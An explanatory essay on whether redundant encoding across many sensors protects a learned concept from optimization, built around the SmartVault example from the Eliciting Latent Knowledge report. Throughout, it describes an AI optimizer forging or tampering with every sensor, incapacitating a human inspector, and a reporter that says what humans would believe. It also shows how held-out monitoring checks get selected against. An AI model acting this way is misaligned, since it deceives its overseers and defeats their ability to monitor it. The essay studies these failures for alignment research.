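# Redundant encoding as protection for a learned concept under optimization

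## What it means for a concept to be encoded in many places

A feature of the world is redundantly encoded in data when many separate parts of the data each carry enough information to recover it. For example, a viewer can work out the speed of a spinning gear from the motion of any patch of the metal, and can tell the colour of a bicycle in a photograph from almost any small piece of its frame.

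The idea matters in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. Designers often cannot write what they want as a formula, so they train a system to recognise it from examples, then use a search procedure to look for actions the system rates highly. These searches often find actions that score well but accomplish nothing. One argument is that a concept with many traces in the data resists this, because cheating would require faking every trace at once. Judging that argument requires knowing what counts as a trace and how much each one must reveal about the concept.

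### A vault and its instruments

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report of the Alignment Research Center. It describes a building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and motors too complicated for the owner to operate. An AI operates them instead. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and its search procedure goes through many sequences and executes the one whose forecast looks best to human judges. The judges can understand the pictures but not the actions. So the chosen sequence may keep thieves out, or it may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture looks equally good in each case.

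Suppose the vault now has a camera facing the pedestal, a scale underneath it, and a light beam that passes through the diamond to a detector. Each is a *channel*, a part of the data that an observer can use on its own to estimate whether the diamond is there. A system trained on records of many nights, labeled "diamond present" or "diamond absent", ends up with some internal variable, its *learned concept*, that goes high when the diamond is there. The *readout rule* is the way this variable combines the channels' readings. The variable might go high when any channel is positive, when a majority are, or only when all are, or it might follow their average. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for actions or inputs that make the learned concept's value high, such as the SmartVault's search procedure. To *forge* a channel is to make it indicate that the diamond is there when it isn't.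 A photograph in front of the lens forges the camera, and a lead weight forges the scale.

Forging is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, held that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimization destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four kinds. In the regressional kind, selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise, so the best-scoring vault plans owe some of their score to lucky errors in the predictor. In the extremal kind, a search reaches conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, such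 as a room full of smoke. In the causal kind, an action breaks the link between measure and goal, and in the adversarial kind, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. Forging a channel is what they call "metric manipulation", a causal case in which someone sets the measure directly without changing anything else, as in their example of a teacher who changes the grades.

Suppose that in the vault example the learned concept depends on the camera alone, and the search compares two plans. One locks the doors and sounds the alarms, which keeps the diamond in the picture on 95 nights out of 100. The other hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, which makes the picture come out right on 99, so the search selects it. This is *single-channel exploitation*, in which the learned concept's value goes up and one channel is false, but the underlying fact is no better than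 before. It requires no intent to deceive, because ranking the plans is enough to produce it. A weaker search that considered only door locks would have done less harm.

If the readout rule also gives some weight to the scale and the beam, the photograph is less effective. The scale reads zero and the beam passes through undisturbed, so two channels conflict with the forgery. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar remedy in which many cameras watch one another. They favor setting up many independent sensors but are unwilling to rely on them.

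### What survives resampling

The formal account of redundancy comes mostly from John Wentworth, who began by asking what makes a concept good. His answer, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, is that people can learn a good concept from many places and apply it in many places. His clearest example is a gear. If one records how every atom moves in a small patch of the gear's surface, a hundred or so atoms, their average velocity around the gear's centre gives the rotation speed, whichever patch one picks. The patches do not share the random motion of individual atoms. In practice a hundred atoms are too few, because heat moves an iron atom at about 200 metres per second, so the average is still off by about 20 metres per second, which is faster than the rims of most gears move. A patch a micrometre across, with tens of billions of atoms, would be large enough.

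Wentworth turns this into a test, which repeatedly picks a variable at random, discards its value, and draws a new one from its probability distribution given all the others. The question is what information about the starting values survives. If a patch of the gear is redrawn, the remaining patches still fix the rotation, so the new patch turns at the old speed while its atoms rattle differently. If the vault camera's picture is redrawn from the scale and the beam, the new picture almost certainly has a diamond in it, but a smudge that was on the lens is gone. *Natural Abstractions*, a long critical survey of Wentworth's programme, points out that statisticians know this procedure as Gibbs sampling. They normally want the sampler to lose information about its starting point quickly, but Wentworth is interested in the information it loses slowly.

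If a coin and a written record of its result always match, each can be restored from the other at every step, and the result is never lost. But if the record is wrong one time in ten, each round of restoring them has about a 20% chance of losing the original result, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about it remains.

A quantity recorded in many imperfect copies can survive repeated resampling for a long time, though not forever, and how long depends on the number of copies. Wentworth's example is a stick of length L, measured n times, each time with a random error of standard deviation σ. Redrawing L from the measurements puts it about σ/√n away from their average, and redrawing the measurements from the new L moves their average by about as much again. Over T rounds, the length drifts by roughly σ√(T/n). With an error of 1 centimetre and 10,000 measurements, a hundred rounds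 shift the length by about a millimetre. Ten thousand rounds shift it by about a centimetre, and by then the measurements indicate the original length no better than a single original measurement would.

Wentworth also claims a theorem that far-apart parts of the system are statistically independent given the information that survives. He wrote the proof to what he calls a physicist's standard of rigour and expects it to contain subtle errors.

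### The exact conditions

Resampling picks out what the other variables *together* preserve. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, require each channel to do the job alone. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the channels and Λ for a *latent*, a variable that nobody observes directly but that an observer can infer from the data. The *redundancy condition* is

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

H is conditional entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after an observer has seen only Xᵢ, and ε is a small tolerance. At ε = 0, each channel alone determines the latent Λ completely. The condition fails if even one channel is uninformative.

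Take a yes/no fact such as the diamond's presence, equally likely either way, so that there is 1 bit of uncertainty before anyone looks. Let the camera err 1% of the time. Whatever it shows, the chance that it is right is 0.99, and the uncertainty left over is

0.99 · log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 · log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Claude Shannon worked out this case in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) and got 0.081 bits. Most of that comes from the rare error, because the person reading the camera does not know which pictures are wrong. The same calculation gives 0.47 bits for a camera that is wrong 10% of the time and about 0.01 bits for one that is wrong once in a thousand pictures. Three instruments with 1% errors therefore meet the redundancy condition at ε = 0.081.

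That figure is an average over the situations in which somebody measured the error rate. The condition holds for one probability distribution, which an optimizer changes. A camera that is wrong on one ordinary night in a hundred may be wrong every night if a search procedure chooses what happens in the room.

The *mediation condition* requires the channels to be independent given Λ, meaning that P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] equals the product of the P[Xᵢ | Λ] or comes within ε bits of it. If someone knows that the diamond is there, an error in the camera should not help them predict the scale's reading. The condition fails if both devices run off a power supply that sometimes sags, because a dark picture then predicts a dead scale.

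A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Many variables meet only one. The colour of the bicycle is redundant over the patches of its photograph, but knowing the colour does not make the patches independent, because one shadow can fall across several of them. The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, but no single roll reveals it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and the chunks are independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell want both conditions because any variable that mediates between the channels also determines every latent redundant over them. This lets two agents with different models of the same data translate a natural latent between them.

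Redundancy depends heavily on how the data is divided into channels. A thousand die rolls treated as separate channels do not encode the die's bias redundantly in this sense, but two blocks of five hundred do, because each block gives a decent estimate of the bias. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias and two batches of a thousand flips. Given one batch, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the majority result of the other, nearly all of it from cases where the coin is close to fair.

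*Calculating natural latents via resampling* notes that earlier versions of the theory used a weaker condition, which requires only that the channels still give about the same information when any one of them is removed. Ten thousand measurements of a stick satisfy this condition, even though each measurement alone is crude. The difference would matter if someone tampered with some of the channels. Under the stronger condition, each untouched channel would contradict the forgery by itself, while under the weaker one it might take all the untouched channels together.

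Two posts of mid-2026 on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, change how to measure redundancy. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* and its sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, use conditional mutual information, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), which is what a second channel still adds about the latent once an observer has seen the first. Conditional entropy counts everything the first channel leaves unknown, so the new error can never exceed the old one. Suppose the camera and the scale each err 1% of the time, independently. The camera alone leaves 0.081 bits and the two together leave 0.021, which puts the redundancy error at 0.060. The sequel also derives an identity that holds for any distribution:

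I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

In words, the part of a concept that an observer cannot get from one channel is either detail the channels do not share or agreement between them that the concept does not explain. For the camera and the scale, the last term is zero and the other terms come to 0.979 − 0.860 = 0.119, which is twice 0.060 up to rounding.

The two measures differ most when the latent contains randomness that no channel reflects, because entropy counts that randomness and conditional mutual information does not. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that whenever a random approximate natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too. According to an update on the LessWrong post that announced their paper, also called *Natural Latents*, the proof had a fatal flaw. They have a $500 bounty on the question.

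The 2026 posts also show why the definition needs a tolerance, since real instruments are never exactly redundant. If two channels carry the same fair bit, and one copy is replaced by a fresh coin flip with probability 1%, the channels still share 0.955 bits of information. But the largest variable that an observer could compute with certainty from either channel alone drops from 1 bit to zero. Every combination of readings is now possible, so the only rule on which both sides always agree is one that gives a constant answer.

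Continuous quantities with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise face a stricter limit. If the latent explains all the agreement between two noisy channels, its redundancy error climbs towards half a bit per channel as the channels become more alike, and falls to zero only when they are identical. This is because a second measurement as good as the first halves the variance, which adds half a bit of information however good the first one was. The *Introduction* to the series calls it unclear how much the Gaussian case reveals about the general one. The half-bit limit does not carry over to the vault, since for a yes/no fact the error shrinks towards zero as the instruments improve. For the gear, half a bit is a small loss, since it makes the margin of error on the speed about 1.4 times wider than two patches would allow.

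### The fact, the shared latent and the learned variable

These conditions describe data, but the owner of the vault cares whether their diamond is on the pedestal. The camera, the scale and the beam share a slightly different latent, which is whether an object with that diamond's look, weight and optics is on the pedestal. If a thief swaps in another diamond of the same cut and mass, every instrument gives its usual reading and the latent keeps its value, even though the owner's diamond is gone. Nobody makes such a swap on ordinary nights, so the latent matches the fact the owner cares about in all the data collected so far.

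The learned concept is a variable inside one trained system, and redundancy in the data does not determine which channels that system reads. If the three instruments agreed on every night in the training records, a system could have come to depend on the camera alone without losing accuracy. *Natural Abstractions* makes a similar distinction when it splits Wentworth's programme into two hypotheses: that many different systems learn similar concepts, and that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those concepts. The paper finds mixed evidence from neural networks on the first hypothesis, and no theorem about latents would settle it.

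Christiano and colleagues give a sharper illustration. Suppose the designers train a "reporter", an extra output attached to the vault's predictor, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, treating the answers of people who watched easy cases as correct. One reporter that fits this training translates the predictor's internal variables into human terms. Another outputs what a person would believe after watching the video. The two always agree on the easy cases but differ when the camera shows a diamond that is not there. If the people who supplied the answers made any mistakes, the second reporter fits the training data better because it reproduces them.

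## The case that many channels protect the concept

Putting a photograph in front of the camera helps a forger less when the scale and the beam also provide evidence about the diamond, and the owner can add more instruments. With enough of them, guarding the diamond should be easier for the optimizer than faking all the evidence for it.

### The premises and the price of a forgery

The argument has five premises:

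1. Each channel reveals the concept, as the redundancy condition requires.
2. The learned concept uses all the channels, so one false reading does not settle its value.
3. Forging costs add up. Forging the camera and the scale costs about as much as forging the camera plus forging the scale.
4. The cost of making the concept true does not grow with the number of channels.
5. The optimizer takes the cheapest route to a high value.

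So with enough channels, the cheapest route is the honest one.

Using a real diamond takes no more effort as instruments are added, because its presence determines every reading. A diamond on the pedestal appears in the picture, weighs down the scale and bends the beam, and any instrument the owner installs next year will register it too. A forger has to do new work to fool each added instrument.

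Suppose, with invented numbers, that forging one channel takes 3 units of some resource, such as time or energy, and that actually guarding the diamond takes 40. If the learned concept goes high only when all channels are positive, forging 13 channels takes 39 units and forging 14 takes 42, so guarding the diamond uses less once there are at least 14 channels. If a majority of positive channels is enough, the optimizer has to forge 14 only when there are at least 26 channels, so protection starts at 26.

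Protection depends on the number of forgeries the readout rule requires multiplied by the effort each one takes, so making channels harder to forge works as well as adding more. If each forgery takes 10 units of effort, five channels are enough under a rule that requires all of them, and eight are enough under a majority rule. One proposal for the vault puts a security tag containing a cryptographic secret inside the diamond. A laser and a fast camera continuously check that the tag holds the secret, without the secret leaving the tag. To fake the picture, a thief would have to extract the secret, or reroute the signals to and from the tag, in the time between two frames. The weak point is the tag, because it must destroy its secret if someone tampers with the diamond, and it needs trustworthy sensors to detect the tampering.

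The assumption that every forgery takes the same effort is a strong one. Each forgery may make the next a little easier, because the same tools can be reused. If each takes 80% as much effort as the one before, the total for any number of channels stays below 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, so forging always takes less effort than the honest plan, which takes 40. At 95%, the total can approach 60, and protection begins at 22 channels instead of 14. At 92.5% or less, protection never begins.

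The comparison also assumes that the honest plan is available. If thieves have already carried the diamond out of reach, the optimizer can only forge or accept a low value. If a high value is worth 100 units to it, forging is worthwhile until there are 34 channels, which take 102 units to fake. Fourteen channels therefore protect the concept only while the diamond can still be kept safe.

The extra effort needed to fake an outcome matters most when nothing else separates faking it from achieving it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a sophisticated predictor that in some sense "doesn't know" whether there are really smiling people in front of the sensors or whether something has tampered with them. The paper describes this situation as extremely weird, but sees a problem if planning against such a predictor turns out to be the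 best way to act competently. The planner then has no reason to avoid tampering except the effort it takes, so the only protection is how much more effort tampering takes than producing real smiles.

### Who draws the conclusion

Wentworth supplies the first premise but not the conclusion. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses redundancy to explain why a concept is easy to learn and widely useful, and does not consider attempts to fake the concept. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, he gives further reasons for studying abstractions. If many kinds of minds arrive at the same abstractions, researchers can hope to find them inside neural networks. And since people care about trees and windows and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields, a good account of abstraction would greatly narrow the search for what people value.

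Wentworth also connects abstraction with optimization there. Only information that persists over distance has any influence far away, so an agent that wants to affect distant things has to work through the abstractions. These are reasons to expect a system to acquire the right concept and act through it. They don't show that the concept will keep tracking the world once a search procedure works to raise the concept's value, so they don't justify crediting Wentworth with the argument that redundancy protects the concept.

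Paul Christiano wrote *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* for the Alignment Research Center (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") in response to several people who had suggested adding sensors to the vault. One hope was that if an AI tampered with one sensor, another would reveal the tampering. Christiano grants that this may work in practice, but he looks for situations in which it fails, such as an AI that searches for sensors and tampers with every one it finds.

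In the comments, a reader suggested that it might be easier to keep the AI from compromising people's sanity, and to hold some sensors back, than to solve the general problem. A reply from the report's side said that this is in some sense exactly the plan, but that somebody still has to make sure there really are happy people deliberating about what to do, and not merely cameras showing such people. The exchange ends with the reader asking whether, if the AI leaves the people alone, one could keep adding sensors until the difference between fooling them all and being honest no longer matters. That question contains the argument that more sensors are harder to fool, along with a condition missing from the numbers above, that the optimizer cannot forge the judges themselves.

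### How the concept combines its channels

The protection depends heavily on what "uses all the channels" means. The table uses the same invented figures, 3 for a forgery and 40 for the real thing. It assumes that each channel gives a yes or a no and is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| The concept goes high when | False channels a forger needs | Channels needed for protection | Real diamonds rejected at that number |
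|---|---|---|---|
| any one channel is positive | one | no number is enough | |
| all channels are positive | all | 14 | 13% |
| at least 90% of channels are positive | nine in ten | 15 | 1% |
| a majority of channels are positive | more than half | 26 | about 1 in 10¹⁹ |

If any one channel is enough to establish the concept, redundancy can make it easier to fake, because a forger only has to fake the weakest channel. If fourteen channels each take 3 units of effort to fake, faking the concept takes 3 units, and adding a fifteenth channel that takes 1 unit lowers that to 1. A system could learn this rule from ordinary data. If each channel alone reveals the fact, as the argument's first premise holds, then relying on whichever channel is working is nearly perfect on that data. Training would even reward the rule if channels often drop out.

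Requiring all the channels to agree rejects some honest plans. The chance that 14 instruments are all right about a real diamond is 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.87, so the rule rejects a real diamond about 13% of the time. If an optimizer must spend 40 again after every rejection, the honest plan costs about 46 per success, while forging costs 42. The honest plan first costs less at 16 channels, where it costs about 47 and forging costs 48. From about 315 channels on, forging costs less again, because the chance that every instrument is right shrinks exponentially as instruments are added, while the cost of forging grows linearly.

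Spare channels fix most of this. If the rule asks for 14 positives out of 16, a forgery still costs 42, but a real diamond fails only when three or more instruments err at once, which happens about one time in 2,000. The cost of a forgery depends on how many positives the rule requires, and the spare channels determine how many honest errors it tolerates. The spares also help the forger, who can choose the cheapest 14 instruments. And if one instrument gives a false positive, the cost drops to 39, below 40. With 16 instruments, that happens on about 15% of the nights when the diamond is gone. So an owner should want the cost of a forgery to exceed 40 by more than the cost of forging one channel.

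A system that weighs ordinary evidence correctly will end up close to a majority vote. When each instrument is right 99 times in 100, each positive reading multiplies the odds that the diamond is there by 99, and each negative reading divides them by 99. From even odds, the more common reading therefore wins. This rule is the most accurate when nobody is forging readings, but it needs nearly twice as many channels to keep a forger out as a rule that requires every channel to read positive. Nothing in ordinary data indicates that someone will fake positives and not negatives, so a designer who expects forgeries in one direction would have to build that in.

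Averaging many channels protects the concept only if there is a limit on how much each channel can contribute. Suppose each instrument usually scores around 10 when the diamond is there and 0 when it isn't, and the concept goes high when the average passes 5. With 14 instruments, a single reading a little over 70 is enough, even if the rest read 0. With a thousand instruments, it takes a reading a little over 5,000, which may be no harder to produce. Statisticians call the share of the data that someone must corrupt to move an estimate arbitrarily far its *breakdown point*, which is practically zero for the mean of a large sample and one half for the median. Clipping every score at 10 would fix the vault's rule, because a forger would then need more than half the instruments. The same problem arises in neural networks, where researchers commonly read a concept off as a weighted sum of internal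 activations with no limit on any of them.

### Sensors that do not count towards the score

Another way to use extra channels is to leave them out of the score. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a post that is probably Wentworth's (commenters address its author as John), applies this to the vault. The predictor forecasts every sensor, but the search procedure, which the post calls the planner, is scored on only some of them, and the rest are *held out*.

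Two plans that fake the diamond on the scored camera get the same score even if one also fakes the held-out sensors. If faking those sensors takes any resource that could make the fake on the scored camera more reliable, the planner will select a plan that leaves them alone. The owner can then compare the forecasts for the held-out and scored sensors, and a mismatch is evidence of tampering. This protection works because the score doesn't reward faking the held-out sensors, so it doesn't require many scored channels or any particular total difficulty of forging them.

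The scheme's clear weakness is that a forgery can fool a held-out sensor by accident. One commenter gave the example of two identical ceiling cameras, one of them held out. A planner that puts up a screen far from both to fool the scored camera also fools the held-out one. A second commenter added that the problem gets worse as the number of scored sensors grows. With a grid of cameras and only a few held out, the easiest plan is probably a single act that fools them all, such as making a counterfeit diamond. On that view, too many scored channels can spoil the check, and the owner should hold out whole kinds of sensing that are as different as possible from the scored kinds.

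An outside thief is a different case, because the thief wants to fool the owner and so has a reason to fool every sensor. The post proposes using information the thief lacks. If earlier readings recorded a tiny flaw in the diamond, a fake made without knowledge of the flaw will lack it, and comparing old and new readings will show the difference. This fails if the thief has the real diamond and can copy its readings exactly. The author has no solution for that case, although he expects that one exists in principle.

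Held-out sensors become weaker evidence with repeated use. If the designers find tampering and keep adjusting the system until the mismatch disappears, they are selecting for systems that pass the check, and some of those will pass by faking the held-out sensors too. One commenter said designers could therefore use the check to discover a failed design only once, and the author agreed. Another thought "once" was too strict, because each failure raises the suspicion that this kind of system tends to fake sensors, which makes a later pass only somewhat less reassuring. A pass still counts for something if the held-out sensors are hard to fake and the designers switch to a wholly different approach after a failure. The first commenter accepted this reasoning but worried that designers might fool themselves by iterating too many times.

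### Codes, attacked sensors and corrupted rewards

Several proven results resemble the protective argument, each under its own assumptions. The simplest concerns the repetition code, in which a sender transmits a single bit n times over a line that may flip some of the copies. If between 1 and n − 1 copies flip, the copies disagree and the receiver can detect the error. If fewer than n/2 flip, the majority is still correct and the receiver can recover the bit. Richard Hamming generalized this in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950), showing that the smallest number of positions in which any two valid messages differ determines how many errors a receiver can detect or correct.

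These counts match the vault's. If 13 of 14 channels are forged, the remaining one still disagrees, which is enough for the strictest readout rule to reject the forgery. A set of n copies can also correct up to a errors while detecting up to b (with b at least a), as long as a + b is less than n. For example, a rule requiring 14 positives out of 16 tolerates two accidental errors and blocks 13 forgeries, and 2 + 13 is less than 16.

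The guarantee holds even if an enemy picks which copies to flip, but only up to the stated number of flips. A repetition code does not itself keep an enemy below that number. The cost argument tries to supply a limit. If forging each channel costs 3 and the optimizer only accepts a total cost below 40, it can forge at most 13 channels. Recovering the truth despite 13 errors takes 27 copies, one more than the majority rule needed. With 26, the forger can produce a 13–13 tie, which stops a fake diamond from passing, but the owner can't tell whether the real one is there.

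*Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014), by Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi, treats a harder case, a physical system such as a power grid whose state changes over time according to known linear equations. An attacker takes over up to q sensors and can make them report anything, and the engineers do not know which ones. The engineers can still work out the true state exactly if and only if every two different starting states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors during the observation period. The reason is the same as for the code. If two states produce different readings on only 2q sensors, the attacker can falsify half of those and make the two cases look identical.

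Redundancy raises that count. If each sensor alone would reveal the whole state when watched for long enough, any two states differ on every sensor, and the engineers can cope with an attack on fewer than half of the sensors. A sensor that measures only one quantity can meet this standard, because a series of readings of a car's position also gives its speed. The redundancy condition can therefore hold for a minute of data even when it fails at each single instant. The three researchers show that almost all linear systems reach the limit of just under half, and that no method can exceed it.

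Their result needs accurate equations and a fixed set of attacked sensors, and the exact version leaves out ordinary measurement noise. Finding the answer can also require trying a vast number of sensor combinations, so they offer a faster method that works when fewer sensors are attacked. They borrowed it from compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing signals from few measurements.

The closest result to the AI case is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2017) suppose that in some states, or situations, the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward. An agent in the usual setup learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the state corrupts the signal, no other observation contradicts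 it. They prove that without limits on where corruption can occur, the true reward any strategy misses in its worst case is at least half of what the worst strategy misses in its own.

The agent does better when it can learn about one state's reward while in another, for instance from a story about that state or from a person's judgment given in a safe place. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward everywhere as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 13, that second condition again requires at least 27 states. The agent then pursues the reward it has inferred and ignores the inflated signal.

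Here redundancy protects a learned goal, in a model built for the purpose. But the theorem takes the number of corrupt states, q, as given and assumes that every other state shows the truth. An optimizer whose plans could corrupt the observations made from a safe state would increase q, and the guarantee would no longer hold once q reached half the vantage points. A designer can therefore use these three results to work out how much redundancy is enough against a known number of forgeries, but estimating that number requires a separate argument about how hard the observations are to forge.

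### Events leave many traces

Philosophers had a version of this argument well before anyone applied it to AI. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), David Lewis wanted to explain why the future depends on what people do now while the past does not. Part of his answer is that an event typically leaves many separate traces, and that many of these, given the laws of nature, would each be enough to establish that the event occurred. Few earlier facts settle in advance that the event will happen, so he called this the asymmetry of overdetermination.

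Lewis's example is Richard Nixon pressing a button that would start a nuclear war. A tiny miracle, a few neurons firing differently, would be enough to make Nixon press it. A second tiny miracle in the wiring could stop the missiles, but there would still be a fingerprint on the button, a recording of the click, a slightly warmer wire, and light from the scene already travelling into space. Removing every sign would take many miracles in many places. Lewis did not have thieves in mind, but his reasoning resembles the cost argument. Someone who wants to hide an event has to change all its traces, which far outnumber its causes.

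Physics gives some idea of how many channels can carry the same information. In *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, Jess Riedel and Wojciech Zurek (2010) calculated how many times sunlight copies an object's position into the light that scatters off it. For a grain of dust a micrometre across, one microsecond of sunlight records its location about a hundred million times. The scattered light leaves at once, so nobody can catch and alter it.

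Carol Cleland applied Lewis's idea to the historical sciences in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002). Geologists cannot rerun the extinction of the dinosaurs, and most of its traces are gone, but they can still be confident about what happened because they don't need all the traces or any particular one. A layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, together with quartz grains marked by enormous pressure, is strong evidence for an impact. Many other small sets of traces might have supported that conclusion equally well. This is close to the redundancy condition in ordinary language, with small groups of traces as the channels.

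The vault has extra protection because a thief must both hide the diamond's removal and fake signs that it is still there, and the fakery leaves its own traces, such as the tape that holds up the photograph. But a trace makes forgery harder for an optimizer only if it feeds into the learned concept. Light that left through the window doesn't help unless some instrument catches it. Because the world is full of traces, the owner could add more channels, but would still have to install them and get the system to use them.

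Adam Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001) that Lewis was wrong about what the laws of nature guarantee. In his example, a cook named Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and some minutes later it has fried. Suppose we take the exact state of the world at that later moment, move the molecules very slightly, and use the laws to work out what must have come before. The real past, in which the egg slid out of its shell, depends on a precise arrangement of those molecules, and almost any small change spoils it. Tracing the altered state backwards in time instead gives an egg that sits in the pan, cools and slowly rots. So there is a possible world that matches this one almost perfectly from that moment on, including the apparent traces of the cracking, in which Gretta never cracked the egg. Lewis thought this would take a large and varied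 set of changes, but one small change is enough.

Such a world obeys the laws of physics but is extremely improbable, since in it a cold, rotten egg would have to freshen and heat itself up. In practice we rule it out by assuming that the universe began in a highly ordered state, which makes pasts of that kind too unlikely to take seriously. Nobody could use Elga's nudge to rob the vault, because it changes which past the world had, and a thief can only affect the future. Covering up an event is therefore as hard in practice as before, and Cleland's geologists can keep working as they do, since they need only very probable conclusions. But the traces are evidence for the event only relative to a judgement about which histories are likely.

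## The case that a strong optimizer corrupts every channel together

Engineers usually measure one thing with several instruments because instruments break. The vault's camera, scale and beam break at different times and for different reasons, so when one fails, the other two contradict it. But a search procedure looks for plans that make the learned concept's value high, and one of the plans it considers may falsify every reading at once, however many instruments the owner has installed.

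### Faults that happen and faults that a search finds

Suppose each of the three instruments wrongly reports a diamond on 1% of the nights when the pedestal is empty, independently of the others. All three are wrong on one such night in a million, which the owner can ignore. Now suppose a search procedure examines plans that leave the pedestal empty, and one in a million of these plans fools all three instruments. A search through a thousand plans has a 0.1% chance of including one, a search through a million has a 63% chance, and a search through ten million almost certainly includes one. The search selects that plan if it scores higher than the plans that don't fool the instruments.

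Each added instrument that errs independently multiplies the number of plans the search must try by 100, so 14 such instruments would require about 10²⁸ plans. But suppose one plan in a billion fools every instrument with a single act, such as putting a counterfeit diamond on the pedestal. Adding instruments does not shrink that fraction. With five instruments, about ten in eleven of the plans that fool the vault already work this way, and with six or sixty, the search still has to try about a billion plans. A search that learns from its near misses needs to try far fewer.

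Selected faults also look different from accidental ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that once the normal link between a scene and its picture breaks, the picture could show almost anything, and it shows an ordinary scene only if somebody worked to make it do so. A camera that fails by accident gives a black frame or a smear, and hardly ever a diamond. The owner therefore learns little from records of accidental faults about the faults a search would select, which are the ones that look like success. Control engineers have a similar gap in their data. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker who can alter several sensors at once. It treats the detector's false-alarm rate as known, because harmless data is enough to measure it, but treats the rate of missed attacks as unknown.

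The vault example also violates an assumption behind the comparison of effort, that the optimizer takes the easiest route to a high value. The SmartVault's search ranks plans by how good their predicted results look, with no penalty for effort. Forging the picture could take ten times as much work as guarding the diamond and still rank higher, if it makes the picture look right on 99 nights instead of 95. A designer could add a penalty for effort, but it would have to be based on a resource that tampering uses more of than honest work does.

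### Getting the predictor to report what it knows

The Alignment Research Center does not expect to solve this by adding sensors. Christiano and colleagues argue that extra sensors may stop working against a sophisticated enough system, and that nobody would know in advance whether they will. It also seems needlessly dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They count a person who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

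Their alternative starts from the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief swaps in a fake, it presumably represents the swap somewhere, because the forecast depends on it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report facts like this, which it represents but its operators cannot see. With a solution, the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan that gets a "no", without a separate instrument for each way of cheating. The presumption fails for the predictors mentioned earlier that cannot tell a real scene from a faked one, though the Alignment Research Center allows that this might not count as a failure of ELK.

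The two reporters described earlier can fit the same training data, which is the obstacle. Christiano and colleagues call the one that translates the predictor's internal variables the *direct translator* and the one that outputs what a person would believe the *human simulator*. They treat the problem as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a possible world in which that method produces the human simulator. One such world is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely, so the builder has to change the method or show that the world is impossible.

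In some rounds the builder tries to get better labels, for example by having a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then taking the labels from the operator, who knows what really happened. This rules out a reporter that copies a casual observer, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human knowledge. That reporter would catch any trick a human operator could think of and still miss one that depends on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could extend human knowledge, but the predictor may learn some things in training far more easily than people could learn them through science. Each improvement makes the judges harder to fool, but it also gives the reporter a better judge to imitate.

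In other rounds the builder looks at how the reporter computes its answers. A human simulator needs the finished forecast of the video, while an honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. So the builder might penalize reporters that rely on the last steps of the prediction. The breaker responds with a scenario in which a very competent robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he controls the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether he will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can then report that the diamond is safe, based on what people will believe.

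Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows from causes to effects and mark an agent's decisions and rewards. In their main example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the training reward cannot depend on it directly, although the AI may be able to infer it from the reports. An agent that always gives the answer its evaluators would mark as true gets as much reward in training as an honest one. The researchers prove that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

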